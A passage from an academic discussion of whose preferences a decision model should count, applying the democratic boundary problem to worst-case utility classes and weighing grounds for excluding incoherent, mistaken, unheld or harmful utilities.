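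Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that the regress depends on a false assumption that a decision is democratic only if its rules were also chosen democratically. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue about a matter. The people then decide it unanimously. Their decision is democratic even though the monarch imposed the rules, and even if the people would have rejected those rules in a vote.

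This is a good answer to the regress because a modeller can write the first list of voters without making every later decision undemocratic. But it does not show whom to put on the list, and a monarch writing such a list could have left out women.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think we can settle who should get a vote by asking why democracy is valuable, though people who value it for different reasons will reach different answers. If votes matter because people know their own interests, the electorate should include those with relevant interests. If votes matter because they protect people from domination, it should include those who cannot escape the decision. Steingrüber and Baum add that even basic rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote, rest on moral assumptions that some people may reject.

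Miller proposes considering together who decides, where the decisions apply and which issues they cover. Suppose a city hospital's patients chose the class for its model, and a rural clinic now wants to use it. It would reduce the mismatch if the rural patients helped revise the class, or if the clinic stopped using the model or used it only for treatments that both groups value alike.

Miller also warns that giving a minority the vote may change nothing, because the majority can still outvote it. Adding the minority's utility to a worst-case class has a more certain effect, because the bound then covers that utility no matter how few people hold it.

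### Grounds for leaving a utility out

A modeller who cannot protect every utility function might exclude those that are incoherent, depend on a false belief, belong to nobody or harm other people. Each criterion has problems with future people, animals or a fanatic whose preferences are consistent.

Incoherence is a reason to reject a description of someone's preferences, but not to exclude the person. No utility function represents cyclic preferences, so the modeller cannot add them as they stand. But the modeller can include both utilities for the environmentalist who drives fast, and the bound will hold whichever one is right. Most people give inconsistent answers to some questions, while a fanatic who cares about only one thing may never contradict himself, so a strict test of coherence could exclude ordinary people and admit the fanatic.

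False beliefs call for a similar remedy. A patient may place almost no value on partial recovery because she wrongly thinks it would stop her from working. The doctor should correct the mistake and ask again. Some philosophers go further and use the preferences people would have after ideal reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves preferences. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. The result may also depend on whether people reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. With animals, the person interpreting their behaviour is more likely to be the one with the false belief.

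Excluding utilities that nobody holds works well for artefacts of a method, such as the investor's sharply bent utility, but badly for future people, who will live with the results of present decisions and hold no utilities yet. Someone has to estimate their utilities, as with animals. Baum points out that whether some future beings exist at all may depend on whether their utilities count today.

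This criterion can reward violence. Baum's later paper describes someone who kills everyone with rival values. A system that counts only living people would then count only people who agree with the killer. A modeller can reduce this danger by including the utilities of people who were alive before the killing.

Large populations create a different problem. Future people could far outnumber the living, and Baum notes that AI systems with standing could be copied in large numbers. If 97 identical systems joined the three people, they would have 97% of the weight in an equal average. A worst-case rule would count those systems as one utility, but it would also count a billion future people as one if they all wanted the same thing.

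Harm to others is the only one of the four criteria that clearly applies to the fanatic. But excluding a harmful utility may not change the test of a coarse model. Suppose someone wants the opposite of what the first person wants, and so values A at 0 and both B and C at 1. A class that protects a utility also protects its opposite, so protecting the first person's utility already protects the harmful one. Predicting accurately for a utility also doesn't require anyone to act on it.

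Excluding the harmful utility does affect which action the group chooses. Including it with the three people's utilities at equal weight raises the average to 0.375 for the first action and 0.423 for the second, so the group now chooses the second. The first person's expected utility is then 0.19 lower than it would be under the first action.

Scaling every utility to the same range limits a fanatic's influence, but it misrepresents anyone who thinks a value should never be traded for others. Baum gives the example of one person who believes in an absolute ban on excessive pollution and another who believes in an absolute right to drive however they like. Giving both views finite strength makes a decision possible, but neither person would accept that as a description of their values.

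Someone also has to define harm. Baum considers excluding murderers and other antisocial people, as some democracies deny convicted felons the vote, but notes that ideas about who is mentally unfit have changed greatly over time. The definition also depends on who already has standing. If farm animals count, a preference for cheap meat can be harmful, and excluding people with harmful preferences could exclude a large part of humanity.
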